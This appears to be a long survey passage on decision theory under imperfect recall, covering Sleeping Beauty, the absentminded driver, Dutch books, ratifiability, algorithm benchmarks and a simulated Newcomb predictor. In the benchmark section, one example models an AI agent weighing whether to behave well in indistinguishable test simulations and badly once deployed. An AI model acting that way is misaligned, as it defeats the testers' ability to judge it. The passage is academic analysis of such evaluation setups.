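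A more general problem comes from Michael Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty". A friend rolls a die and leaves a coloured paper in Beauty's room. If the roll is odd, the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, and if it is even, the order is reversed. Suppose she wakes and sees red. This rules out heads with an even roll, because she would then have woken only once, to blue paper. Of the three equally likely histories that remain, only one has heads, so Briggs's halfing rule now gives heads 1/3. Blue paper would have the same effect, so seeing either colour turns a halfer into a thirder, even though the colour is irrelevant to the coin.

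Almost any detail that differs between the two awakenings has this effect. Beauty could toss a coin ten times whenever she wakes and look at the sequence. In the driver's case, a random number plate on the car in front would be enough, since a drive that passes both exits has two chances to include that plate. The rules then differ appreciably only if the two exits look alike even in their irrelevant details. Some halfers reply that the rule needs reformulating. One proposal treats the present awakening as a random draw from all the awakenings in its history, which keeps the credence in heads at 1/2 whatever colour the paper is.

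Both rules also give some credences that differ from the known chances. Suppose the experimenters toss a fair coin on Tuesday too, and nothing depends on the result. By Schwarz's figures, a halfer's credence in tails is 1/2 for Monday's toss but 3/8 for "today's" toss, while a thirder's is 2/3 for Monday's toss and 1/2 for today's.

In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz traces the disagreement between halfers and thirders to whether there are rules for how rational beliefs should change over time. If there are, halfing is the most plausible answer, because Beauty's Sunday beliefs constrain her Monday ones. If rationality concerns only how beliefs fit the evidence at a single moment, the answer is thirding. Schwarz accepts such rules and is a halfer.

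### Four combinations

Suppose a CDT driver considers continuing instead of leaving. At the first exit this raises his expected payoff by 4 − 3q, and at the second it lowers his payoff by 3. Under thirding these effects balance at q = 2/3, as in Aumann, Hart and Perry's analysis. Under halfing, the expected gain from continuing is

(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) − 3(q/2) = 4 − 6.5q + 1.5q²,

which is zero at q ≈ 0.74. A halfer who expects to follow the best plan values continuing at 5/3 and leaving at 4/3, so he would abandon the plan and drive on.

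For EDT, choosing p is evidence that the driver uses p at both exits. Under halfing, each possible drive keeps its prior probability, so each p has the same value as it had in the bar, and the best p is 2/3. Under thirding, EDT maximises the average payoff per visit, which gives p ≈ 0.53.

Piccione and Rubinstein's answer of 4/9 follows from thirding if the driver treats his choice as evidence of what he does at the other exit but not of where he is. This combination is awkward for EDT, because if choosing to leave is evidence that he leaves at every exit, it is also evidence that he never got past the first. If he counts both kinds of evidence, EDT's answer under thirding is 0.53.

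| | Probability of continuing | Expected payoff from the bar |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT with halfing | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| CDT with halfing | about 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT with thirding | about 0.53 | 1.28 |
| EDT with thirding, location credence held fixed | 4/9 | 1.19 |

The 900 drivers show why two of the pairs agree with the plan. If they all become slightly more likely to continue, each extra decision to continue gains 2 on average at the first exit and loses 3 at the second. With 900 visits to the first and 600 to the second, the gains and losses cancel (900 × 2 = 600 × 3), as they should at the best plan. CDT evaluates an act only by its effects at one visit, so it needs a rule that counts every visit, as thirding does.

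Halfing replaces the 900 and 600 with 600 and 300. The gains now appear to exceed the losses (1,200 against 900), so the CDT driver continues too often. Counting visits is unnecessary under EDT, which already evaluates a choice by what happens at both exits. Combining EDT with thirding counts the longer drives twice, once because the choice covers both exits and again because the driver is more likely to be on such a drive.

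### Bets that guarantee a loss

Philosophers often test credences with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock published one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each awakening, he sells her a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 overall in either case.

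The Sunday bet is fair. A halfer who follows CDT also considers the waking bet fair, since ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, and a few extra cents would persuade her to take it. A halfer who follows EDT refuses. She reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at every awakening, so tails would cost her $20 and the bet is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −$5.

Briggs devised a similar trap for thirders who follow EDT. The Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and each waking bet loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Again, accepting every bet loses $5 however the coin lands. The table shows what each Beauty thinks the waking bets are worth.

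| | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| EDT with halfing | −$5.00 | −$5.00 |
| CDT with halfing | $0 | −$7.50 |
| EDT with thirding | −$10.00 | $0 |

The first two rows differ only by a factor of 1.5, the expected number of awakenings. A thirder multiplies the probability of each history by the number of awakenings in it, while an evidential reasoner multiplies the winnings by the same number. They therefore accept the same bets. Briggs proves that anyone who bets like this is safe from Dutch books, provided she is certain to bet the same way at all awakenings she can't tell apart, accepting a bet is no evidence about what she is betting on, and accepting it has no effects beyond the stated payoff.

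The agent must also know how the bookmaker will behave. Joseph Halpern proposed a Dutch book against thirders in which the Sunday bet is the same as Briggs's and the waking bet loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails. Hitchcock had already pointed out that this works only by deception. If the bookmaker offers the second bet on Monday alone, an informed Beauty will realise it is Monday when she hears the offer and refuse. If he offers it at every awakening, she ends up $5 ahead on tails.

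Briggs reaches the same pairing by measuring how far credences are from the truth. Let h be Beauty's credence in heads, and let her error at an awakening be (1 − h)² if the coin landed heads and h² if it landed tails. Her expected total error over all awakenings is ½(1 − h)² + ½ × 2h², which is lowest at h = 1/3. Averaging the errors within each history instead gives ½(1 − h)² + ½h², which is lowest at h = 1/2. Briggs argues that a causal reasoner should care about the total, because an error on one day does not cause an error on the other, and that an evidential reasoner should care about the average, because she would otherwise count the same error twice.

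Briggs grants that it may seem odd for a theory of choice to affect how likely someone thinks it is that a coin landed heads, but replies that the usual defences of probabilistic belief already rely on practical considerations. The results are also conditional, so people can use them to argue from a decision theory to a credence or from a credence to a decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, a defence of halfing from 2026, accepts that Hitchcock's bets guarantee a loss for a halfer who follows CDT and concludes that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* instead denies that a halfer who is vulnerable to such bets must be irrational. Two-boxers already need a similar defence, since they expect to leave with less money than one-boxers and still think they chose correctly.

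### When the awakenings look different

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops this assumption and finds a set of bets on which evidential reasoners are sure to lose, whether they are halfers or thirders.

Beauty now wakes on both days, and two fair coins determine the colour of her room. The first makes Monday's room white or black. The second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. If she wakes in a white room, there are three equally likely possibilities: Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, and Tuesday after a black room. The second coin came up "opposite" in two of the three, so her credence that it did is 2/3. Halfers and thirders agree here because each of these histories contains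 two awakenings, only one of them in a white room.

Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins 22 if the second coin comes up "grey" and loses 20 otherwise. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another that wins 9 if that coin came up "opposite" and loses 24 otherwise. If it came up "grey", she gets the second offer once, for a total of 22 − 24 = −2. If it came up "opposite", she gets it twice, for −20 + 9 + 9 = −2.

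Under CDT, the second bet is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so she refuses it. An evidential reasoner in the white room notices that black and white play the same role in the problem, so if she accepts here, she very probably accepts in the black room too. "Opposite" would then bring her 18, and the bet is worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She therefore accepts, and she would accept in a black room for the same reason.

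Conitzer argues that the agent's evidence is biased. She treats her choice as settling what she does in black rooms, but seeing white walls has ruled out the only history in which betting in a black room loses money. Before the experiment, a policy of always accepting the second bet has an expected loss of 3. Updateless EDT would therefore refuse the bet, as would a version of EDT that treats a choice as evidence only about situations with exactly the same observations. That restriction is hard to justify on evidential grounds, because the symmetry between the rooms makes her choice in one strong evidence about her choice in the other.

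### Whether thirding causes the driver's paradox

In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) argues that the paradox exists only for thirders. When a driver with the best plan reaches an exit, thirding changes his probabilities for the disastrous area, home and the motel from 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9 to 1/5, 4/15 and 8/15, so the plan appears to be worth 1.6 there instead of 4/3. Halfing leaves these probabilities and the value of every policy unchanged.

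This is a good argument against combining thirding with EDT, which would have the driver switch to 0.53. It is weaker against combining thirding with CDT. A driver who does that also values the plan at 1.6, but he values every alternative equally, so the higher figure does not lead him to change plans. The 2008 draft is wrong to object that Aumann, Hart and Perry's test has no solution if there is another motel at the first exit, so that leaving there has a payoff of 1. Continuing would then gain 3 − 3q at the first exit and lose 3 at the second, and with thirding these balance at q = 1/2. The payoff from the bar, 1 + 3p − 3p², is also highest at p = 1/2.

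CDT causes trouble for halfers too, and Schwarz's treatment of it differs from the table of four combinations. The 0.74 in the table comes from comparing two acts, leaving and continuing, and treating a randomised choice as a weighted average of them. Schwarz instead makes each biased coin a separate option. Suppose a coin tells the driver to continue with probability b. A halfer who uses it at every exit thinks that the toss at the first exit has probability b of telling him to continue. But half of that probability belongs to the case where he has already reached the second exit. Given that he is at the first, the probability is only

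(b/2)/(1 − b/2) = b/(2 − b).

For a fair coin this is 1/3, which corresponds to Lewis's 2/3 for heads on learning that it is Monday.

As a result, the value of a coin is no longer a weighted average of the values of the two acts. The threshold between preferring to leave and preferring to continue is still 0.74. But a driver who expects to use a coin with that bias values it at about 1.32, and values leaving or continuing without a coin at about 1.49, so he would rather do either than toss it. Schwarz concludes in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* that no coin gives such a driver a stable choice. A causal halfer could avoid this by judging a toss by its known chance, b, instead of his credence about how it lands at the first exit. The value of a coin would then be a weighted average again, and 0.74 would be stable.

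The answer changes again if the driver has no coin and is certain that he does the same thing at both exits. Let c be his credence that he continues. His credence that he is at the first exit and about to leave is 1 − c, and his credence that he is on a drive that passes both exits is split equally between them, with c/2 for each. Under CDT, leaving is worth 2c and continuing is worth 4 − 3c, so he is undecided at c = 4/5. This is his credence about what he does, whereas 0.74 is the chance that he continues at each exit.

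By 2015, Schwarz no longer blamed thirding alone and held that the four combinations lead to four different solutions. These solutions can differ even though 2/3 appears twice in the table. With coins as options, EDT with halfing ranks the 2/3 coin above every other. Under CDT with thirding, a driver who expects to use that coin merely has no reason to prefer another, and any state of indecision that averages 2/3 is equally acceptable. EDT with thirding selects the 0.53 coin, and CDT with halfing yields no stable choice.

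### Whether "here" has a probability

Some people reject the question that both rules answer. In the LessWrong post *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, dadadarren (2021) argues that "this is the first exit" has no probability. The driver picks out "here" by his own immediate experience, not by drawing a location from a defined set, so nothing fixes a distribution over where it could be. On this view, the only meaningful expected payoff is the one calculated at the bar, and the driver should keep to his plan because he has learned nothing new.

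The post supports this with another example from Aumann, Hart and Perry. A road has three exits that look the same and pay 7, 0 and 22 in order, and driving past all of them pays 2. Always leaving is the best plan and pays 7. Continuing with probability 1/2 averages only 6.5 per drive, but a driver at an exit who uses thirding values it at 50/7, or about 7.14. Neither policy gives a CDT driver a reason to deviate. dadadarren objects that the driver can never average 7.14 per drive, and that Aumann and colleagues ignore this figure when they tell him to follow the plan.

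A commenter, JBlack, replies that 7.14 is a real average for a different situation, in which several drivers share the road, a lottery assigns each decision to a different person, and everyone who decides receives the final payoff. A randomly chosen decision-maker should then expect the average payoff per decision. On this view, the mistake is to maximise that average for a single driver, who is paid once per drive. Another commenter simulated the original problem with the 4/9 policy and found that 9/13 of all decisions were made at the first exit, as thirding predicts.

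dadadarren accepts the lottery version but says that its probabilities are not self-locating, because a random process places the drivers. The simulation doesn't settle the matter either. It shows how often drivers are at each exit, and a sceptic can accept that frequency without treating it as one driver's credence about where he is now.

Bets are harder for the sceptic to dismiss. Suppose that at every exit someone offers the driver a ticket that pays $1 if this is the first exit. In the bar, he can work out that buying at every exit brings in $1 per drive and costs the price times 1 + q on average. He should buy if the price is below 1/(1 + q), which is 60 cents under the best plan. This threshold equals the thirder's credence that he is at the first exit, but he has found it without assigning any probability to being there.

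So a sceptic can bet sensibly by choosing a policy in advance, but he can't use CDT to evaluate his current act on its own.

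## When causal choices agree with the best plan

A driver who follows CDT and uses thirding has no reason to depart from his best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that the best plan is likewise ratifiable for CDT with thirding in any problem where the agent's policy matters only because the agent, or an exact copy of it, follows that policy at every place that looks the same.

The converse is false, since some ratifiable policies are much worse than the best plan.

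### The proof for the driver

If the driver expects to continue with probability q, continuing instead of leaving gains him 4 − 3q at the first exit and loses him 3 at the second. Only a fraction q of drives reach the second exit, so per drive the two exits contribute

(4 − 3q) + (−3q) = 4 − 6q.

This is also the slope of the planning value, the expected payoff judged from the bar, 4q − 3q². The two agree because a slightly higher chance of continuing changes what the driver does on few drives, and almost never at both exits. For example, if the driver raises q from 0.50 to 0.51, the slope of 1 implies a gain of 0.01, and the true gain is 0.0097. The difference comes from the one drive in 10,000 on which the change would affect both acts.

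Thirding weights the exits by visits, so the advantage CDT assigns to continuing, (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), is this slope divided by the expected number of visits. That number is positive, so CDT favours continuing exactly when a small increase in q would improve the plan. The slope is zero at the best plan, so CDT is indifferent there.

### The general theorem

The same argument works for an agent that moves through any series of states. In each state the agent makes an observation, which may be the same in several states, and its act depends only on that observation. Any memory counts as part of the observation. The act, together with chance, determines the next state, until the run ends with a payoff. The expected number of steps has to be finite, or thirding would not give well-defined credences. Newcomb's problem fits this description only if the predictor forecasts by running the agent's policy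 in a situation that looks the same to the agent as the real one.

Take a policy that sometimes chooses act a after a certain observation, and move a small probability ε from a to another act, b.

1. At each state with that observation, let the gain be the expected payoff of doing b now and following the policy afterwards, minus the same quantity for a.
2. The planning value changes by approximately ε times the sum, over these states, of the expected visits to the state times the gain there. The error is of order ε², because it comes from runs in which the shift changes two or more acts.
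3. Since thirding's credences are proportional to expected visits, the sum in step 2 is the total number of expected visits times the gain that CDT expects from b.

If CDT preferred an act b to an act a that a best plan uses, a small enough shift from a to b would raise the planning value. No shift can raise the planning value of a best plan, so CDT never prefers another act to one that a best plan uses.

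Cooper and colleagues also give an exact condition for ratifiability, which they credit to Oesterheld and Conitzer. A policy is ratifiable if and only if the slope of the planning value, moving from that policy towards any single act, is zero or negative. In the driver's problem, only q = 2/3 meets this condition. At q = 0 the slope towards continuing is 4, and at q = 1 the slope towards leaving is 2, so neither is ratifiable.

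The argument depends on small shifts in the probabilities of acts, so an absentminded agent needs a way to randomise. If the driver can't randomise, the best plan is not ratifiable. An agent that never makes the same observation twice in one run doesn't need to randomise. Its planning value is linear in the probability of each act, so switching completely from one act to another helps whenever a small shift does.

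Piccione and Rubinstein did not think the theorem settled how the driver should reason. An agent with perfect recall can work backwards from its last decision, and its beliefs at each point do not depend on its earlier choices. With imperfect recall, its beliefs do depend on those choices, so we must also assume that the agent can change its present act while its beliefs and other acts stay fixed.

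### Ratifiable policies that are worse than the best plan

Suppose the first exit now pays 1, the second pays 0, and driving past both pays 2. The planning value is

(1 − p) + 2p² = 1 − p + 2p²,

and always continuing is best, with a payoff of 2. But a driver who expects always to leave is certain that he is at the first exit. If he continued, he would expect to leave at the second exit and get 0. Leaving now pays 1, so he leaves.

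| Probability of continuing | Slope of the planning value | Planning value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |

All three policies are ratifiable, even continuing with probability 1/4, which has the lowest planning value. Under that policy, the driver expects to lose 0.5 by continuing at the first exit and to gain 2 by continuing at the second, but he reaches the second a quarter as often, so the two cancel out. The policy is fragile, because he will prefer to continue if he expects to continue slightly more often, and to leave if he expects to continue slightly less often. Always leaving is more robust, because he will prefer to leave as long as he gives himself less than a 1/4 chance of continuing at the other exit.

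A policy can even be ratifiable when some very small change would improve it. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives an example with two kinds of decision. The agent may face the first kind twice, choosing left, centre or right with probabilities l, c and r. In the second kind it chooses X with probability x and Y otherwise. The planning value is

5lrx + r(1 − x).

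An agent that always chooses centre and X gets 0. If it instead went left with probability ε/2 and right with probability ε/2, its expected payoff would be 5ε²/4, which is more than 0 for any ε > 0. A CDT agent doesn't detect this improvement, because the payoff of 5 requires going left on one visit and right on the next, and a single departure from the policy can't do both.

EDT with halfing detects it, because EDT compares what happens when the agent changes its policy at every visit of the same kind. But a policy can pass the test for EDT with halfing and still fall short of the best plan. If the agent always chooses right and Y, it gets 1, and changing only one of the two kinds of decision doesn't help. The best plan is to choose left and right with probability 1/2 each, and then X, which gets 5/4. In general, every best plan passes the test for EDT with halfing, and every policy that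 passes that test also passes the test for CDT with thirding. Neither implication holds in reverse.

### Coordinating with oneself

Some people find the reasoning of the driver who always leaves absurd enough to discredit CDT with thirding. He knows the whole road and knows he will think the same way at the second exit. Driving on twice would double his payoff, yet he treats his own next act as an obstacle to work around.

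Defenders of the combination can reply that it permits the best plan and only lacks a way to select it. People with identical interests can also fail to coordinate on the best plan. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both receive 2 if both go right, 1 if both go left and 0 otherwise. If each expects the other to go left, each should go left, and neither has misjudged the effects of their own act. *Imperfect-Recall Games* applies the same payoffs to one agent that makes two choices and forgets the first before making the second. Always going left is ratifiable there too, even if the payoff for going right twice rises from 2 to a million.

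EDT also fails to coordinate in this example if it treats the choice at one decision point as no evidence about the choice at the other. So some failures to coordinate aren't due to CDT. But this defence doesn't fully apply to the road that pays 1, 0 and 2. Its two exits look identical, and EDT with halfing continues because always continuing pays 2 and always leaving pays 1. The failure there comes from evaluating one visit at a time.

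Aumann, Hart and Perry say the driver must coordinate at the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein quote them as saying that "coordination can take place only before he starts out". The driver would choose a good ratifiable policy in advance and then find no reason to abandon it. This is sensible for someone who had a chance to plan. Gilboa's two agents had no such chance, and neither did an agent that finds itself at an exit, so they need some other reason to expect the best policy.

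CDT agents also can't choose between ratifiable policies by comparing how valuable each seems at an exit. On Aumann, Hart and Perry's road with three exits, for example, the policy that seems more valuable at an exit earns less per drive. An agent has to compare the policies' planning values instead. Since the best plan is always ratifiable, this comparison just selects the best plan, which the agent could have found without using CDT. The theorem therefore gives a CDT agent a reason to keep the best plan once it has adopted it, but doesn't help the agent find that plan.

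The difficulty disappears when payoffs add up. Suppose each of Sleeping Beauty's awakenings has its own bet, and her choices don't affect how often she wakes. Her planning value is then linear in each probability she chooses, so every ratifiable policy is a best one. Conitzer finds in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that in such additive games a thirder who follows CDT always maximises the planning value, while a halfer sometimes does not. The driver's payoffs are not additive, because what he gains at one exit depends on what he does at the other.

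### Judging a change from the planning standpoint

So far, the driver has asked how much he would gain from changing his act, given that he is at an exit. *Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that AI systems and teams should instead ask how much the change would add to the planning value. For the driver, this is the gain per drive, 4 − 6q, rather than the gain per visit. Both gains give the same ratifiable policies.

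How much a choice matters can depend greatly on whether it is judged when the agent makes it or from the beginning. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, with the same payoffs as before (2 for two rights, 1 for two lefts, 0 otherwise), but now remembers its first choice. It goes right first with probability 0.99. If it has gone left, then going left again is worth 1 more than going right. Judged from the beginning, planning to go left again in that case adds only 0.01 to the expected payoff, because the agent goes left first with probability 0.01. The paper accepts that the figure of 1 may suit people who care about how their acts affect their current selves, but holds that a team, or an AI system acting in many places, should care about the overall result.

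From the planning standpoint, the driver needs to know how often he visits each exit, but not how confident he should be that he is at the first. A halfer who adopted this standpoint would act as CDT with thirding recommends. This makes thirding seem more like a way of counting visits than a claim about what the driver should believe. However, a causal decision theorist may object that the planning standpoint doesn't address the driver's question, which was what to do now, given his present beliefs.

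The planning standpoint also avoids a technical problem with thirding. If a policy never leads to some situation, thirding divides zero visits by zero and gives no credences there. The usual remedy is to add a rule for forming beliefs in situations the agent was sure it would never face. The planning standpoint needs no such rule, because changing the policy in a situation that never arises adds nothing to the planning value.

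The disadvantage is that the agent can then plan anything for those situations. Suppose the agent that remembers its first choice plans to go left at every point. Going right first would lead to a mismatch and a payoff of 0, so it goes left and gets 1. If it had considered what to do after going right, it would have chosen right again for 2, and its first choice would have changed too. But that situation never arises under its policy, so from the planning standpoint the mistake does not lower its payoff. An inferior policy can therefore be ratifiable even for an agent that forgets nothing.

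The gain per drive is also a guide only to small changes. On the road that pays 1, 0 and 2, a driver who always continues gets 2. Leaving at the first exit would lower his payoff by 1, and leaving at the second would lower it by 2. The formula subtracts both losses, although no drive can end at both exits, so it gives leaving a value of 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, which is less than any payoff on the road.

### How hard these policies are to find

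Each further visit to a situation adds another factor to the planning value, so the value is a polynomial in the probabilities the agent chooses. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* also shows that any polynomial can be turned into a decision problem of this kind. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximizing an arbitrary polynomial over probabilities that add up to 1.

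A ratifiable policy is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, where no available direction slopes upward. This makes ratifiability easy to check, because the agent only has to compare its policy with each single act. It also suggests searching for a ratifiable policy by starting with any policy and repeatedly adjusting it uphill.

The table gives the 2023 and 2024 papers' results on how hard it is for a single agent to find each kind of policy. "Moderate precision" allows computing time to grow as a power of 1/error. "Fine precision" requires an error that can be exponentially small.

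| Policy | Moderate precision | Fine precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Satisfies EDT with halfing | Polynomial time, if the number of acts per situation is bounded | PLS-complete, under the same condition |
| Satisfies CDT with thirding | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

The entries for the best plan are for deciding whether any policy reaches a given value. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Problems in PLS and CLS always have a solution that repeated local improvements can reach, in separate steps for PLS and along a smooth slope for CLS. The number of improvements may be enormous, so these problems are probably hard too, but less so than NP-complete ones.

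The 2023 result for CDT required a known lower limit on how often the agent visits each situation it ever visits. Without that limit, a tiny error in the planning value could become a large error in the value per visit. The 2024 paper removes this requirement by judging changes from the planning standpoint.

Finding a ratifiable policy that is also good is much harder. Deciding whether some ratifiable policy reaches a given planning value is NP-hard. This follows from the theorem, since the best plan is itself ratifiable. An agent therefore cannot avoid the difficulty of planning by searching only among the policies CDT accepts.

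With several players, CDT's weaker standard has another advantage. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's one-visit test to many players and proves that every finite game has at least one set of policies that passes. Such a set may not exist if the test lets players change their whole policies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the example of a footballer who picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before kicking. The shot works only if the two choices match. If the footballer and the goalkeeper both randomise evenly at every choice, the footballer can't gain by changing either choice alone, but would gain by committing both to the same side. The goalkeeper would then have a reason to cover that side, and no set of policies is stable when players can change their whole policies.

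### A test of the algorithms

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) compares algorithms on 61 problems, the largest with about 23 million nodes in its decision tree. The problems are of three types:

- **Simulation.** A tester runs an AI agent in simulations that the agent can't tell from real use, and deploys it only if it behaves well in all of them.
- **Detection under privacy rules.** An agent looks for groups of suitable candidates in a network, such as potential blood donors, and must forget every unsuitable candidate it has checked. One version is a game of Battleship in which the player forgets its misses.
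- **Random.** A program generates a decision tree with payoffs between 0 and 1.

A small simulation problem shows how an inferior ratifiable policy can arise in practice. A deployed agent gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. The tester runs up to two simulations, each with probability 4/5, and an agent that misbehaves in one gets 0. If g is the probability that the agent behaves well, its planning value is

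(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g),

where the first factor is the chance of deployment. The best plan for the agent is to behave well about 55% of the time, for a value of about 2.43. But always behaving badly is ratifiable, with a value of 2. An agent that expects to misbehave everywhere else gives itself a 1/5 chance of being deployed already, in which case behaving well costs 9. It has a 4/5 chance of being in a simulation, where behaving well gains only 2, since it will probably fail the next simulation. On average it would lose 0.2 by behaving well once.

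The researchers compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for the best plan, with methods that look only for a ratifiable policy. Ordinary gradient descent follows the slope in steps of a chosen size, and AMSGrad adapts its steps to past slopes. For each act, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that act would have been than the current policy. It then chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals, so it needs no step size. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero.

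Each algorithm had four hours for most problems. The table gives the share of the 61 problems on which each algorithm reached the required precision, and the share on which it matched the best value any algorithm found.

| Algorithm | Reached the required precision | Matched the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
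| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi failed to finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes and on other problems with more than about 20,000. On a simulation problem with 13,000 nodes, Gurobi took over four minutes to find a policy that RM+ found in one second. Regret matching did well even though the researchers favored the competing methods by reporting the best of four step sizes for gradient descent and the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad. AMSGrad was often faster but found policies with lower values. On a detection problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad finished in 23 minutes with a value of 15.87, while RM+ took more than three hours and reached 16.36.

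On the simulation problems, the methods that look for ratifiable policies nearly always agreed with one another and, where Gurobi finished, with the best plan. They did less well on the random problems. On one with 24,000 nodes, RM+ found a policy worth 0.66, while Gurobi found one worth 0.72 before running out of time. On another with 35,000 nodes, RM+ found a policy worth 0.92 and Gurobi found one worth 1.00. Both RM+ policies were ratifiable to within the required precision, but clearly not the best.

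The paper also constructs problems where the methods do far worse. In one, the planning value is 16x²(1 − x)², where x is the probability of the first of two acts. This could describe an agent that chooses four times and gets 16 if it picks the first act twice and then the second act twice. The best plan is to choose each act with probability 1/2, which has a value of 1. Unless regret matching starts at exactly that plan, its first step is so large that it moves to always choosing the same act. That policy has a value of 0, and the algorithm stays there because changing any single act would not produce the winning sequence.

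## The chance of being a simulation run by the predictor

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its prediction by simulating the agent in detail and observing how many boxes the simulated agent takes. The agent then faces the same choice in two places, like the absentminded driver, and can't tell which one it is in. Its choice determines which boxes it takes home if it is in the real room, and whether the predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box if it is in the simulation. If the agent assigns even a small probability to being in the simulation, CDT can recommend taking one box, without a policy node or backward causation.

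### Three premises

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a blog post from November 2005, offered the argument as a way to take one box while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, made it independently, having written a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier that the journal *Mind* rejected. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, dates his own version to around 2002 and acknowledges Neal's. The argument has three premises:

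1. Only a detailed simulation of the agent's thoughts can predict the choice accurately.
2. The simulated agent is conscious and can't tell that it is a simulation.
3. The simulated agent's choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.

To support the claim about accuracy, Aaronson imagines an agent who remembers a summer camp while choosing, counts the letters in three names from that memory, and takes one box because the total is odd. A predictor would have to reproduce the whole train of thought to foresee this. Almost any memory could determine the choice in the same way, so Aaronson calls predicting it "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it could predict everything else about the agent too. Neal adds that anyone who wants to treat the problem as a paradox should at least suggest another way to predict so well without backward causation.

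The premise about consciousness relies on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, a sufficiently detailed simulation of the agent has experiences like the agent's. The agent can't find out whether they are the simulation by pinching themselves, because the simulated agent would do the same and feel the same pinch.

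The causal premise requires only ordinary causation. The simulation runs before the predictor fills the boxes, so the graph has arrows from the simulated choice to the forecast, from the forecast to the money, and from the real choice to the money.

### How much the agent gains

The table shows what the real agent receives in each case. The "other" choice is the simulated agent's if the agent is real, and the real agent's if the agent is a simulation.

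| | Other choice: one box | Other choice: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is real and takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent is real and takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent is simulated and takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent is simulated and takes both | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking one box costs $1,000 if the agent is real and gains $1,000,000 if it is a simulation, whatever the other choice is. If s is the agent's credence that it is a simulation, and it wants the real agent to have the money, then CDT values one-boxing over two-boxing by

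1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s).

At s = 1/2, the expected gain from taking one box instead of two is $499,500. The gain is positive whenever s is above 1/1001, so an agent that is 99.8% sure of being real should still take one box.

Halfing and thirding both give s = 1/2 here, because every history contains one simulated choice and one real one. A policy of one-boxing with probability p has a planning value of 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which has a slope of $999,000. Dividing this by the two visits gives $499,500 again, consistent with the theorem about CDT with thirding. The total payoff is the sum of what each choice contributes, so one-boxing is also the only ratifiable policy.

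EDT also recommends taking one box, but calculates the advantage differently. In his 2026 paper, Neal puts it at $999,000 × R, where R is the probability that the simulated and real choices match. With a nearly perfect simulation, this is about twice CDT's figure, because EDT also counts the agent's choice as evidence about the other choice. At R = 1/2, the agent's choice is no evidence about the other one, and the two theories give the same figure.

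The two rules for self-locating belief give different answers when the number of choices can vary. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a fair coin. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the opaque box according to the result. After heads, it fills the box at random without a simulation, so it is right half the time after heads and 75% of the time overall. The case has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, with one choice after heads and two after tails.

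| | Credence in being a simulation | Advantage of one box under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | about $332,667 |

Judged in advance, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. The difference, $499,000, divided by the expected 1.5 choices gives the thirder's figure.

Halfers and thirders can disagree about what to do only if the predictor rarely simulates anyone. Suppose it runs a simulation with probability k and otherwise guesses, so that its accuracy is (1 + k)/2. A thirder's credence in being simulated is k/(1 + k), which exceeds 1/1001, the threshold for taking one box, if k is above 0.001. At k = 0.001 the accuracy is 50.05%, which is also where EDT starts to recommend one box in the ordinary problem. A halfer's credence is k/2, so a halfer keeps taking both boxes until the accuracy reaches about 50.1%.

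### A predictor that sorts people into categories

Neal's 2026 paper describes another predictor, which could work with present technology and simulates nobody. It sorts people into categories by traits such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have studied philosophy. To find out how many people in each category take one box, it tricks a sample of them into believing they are already facing a reliable predictor, and watches what they do.

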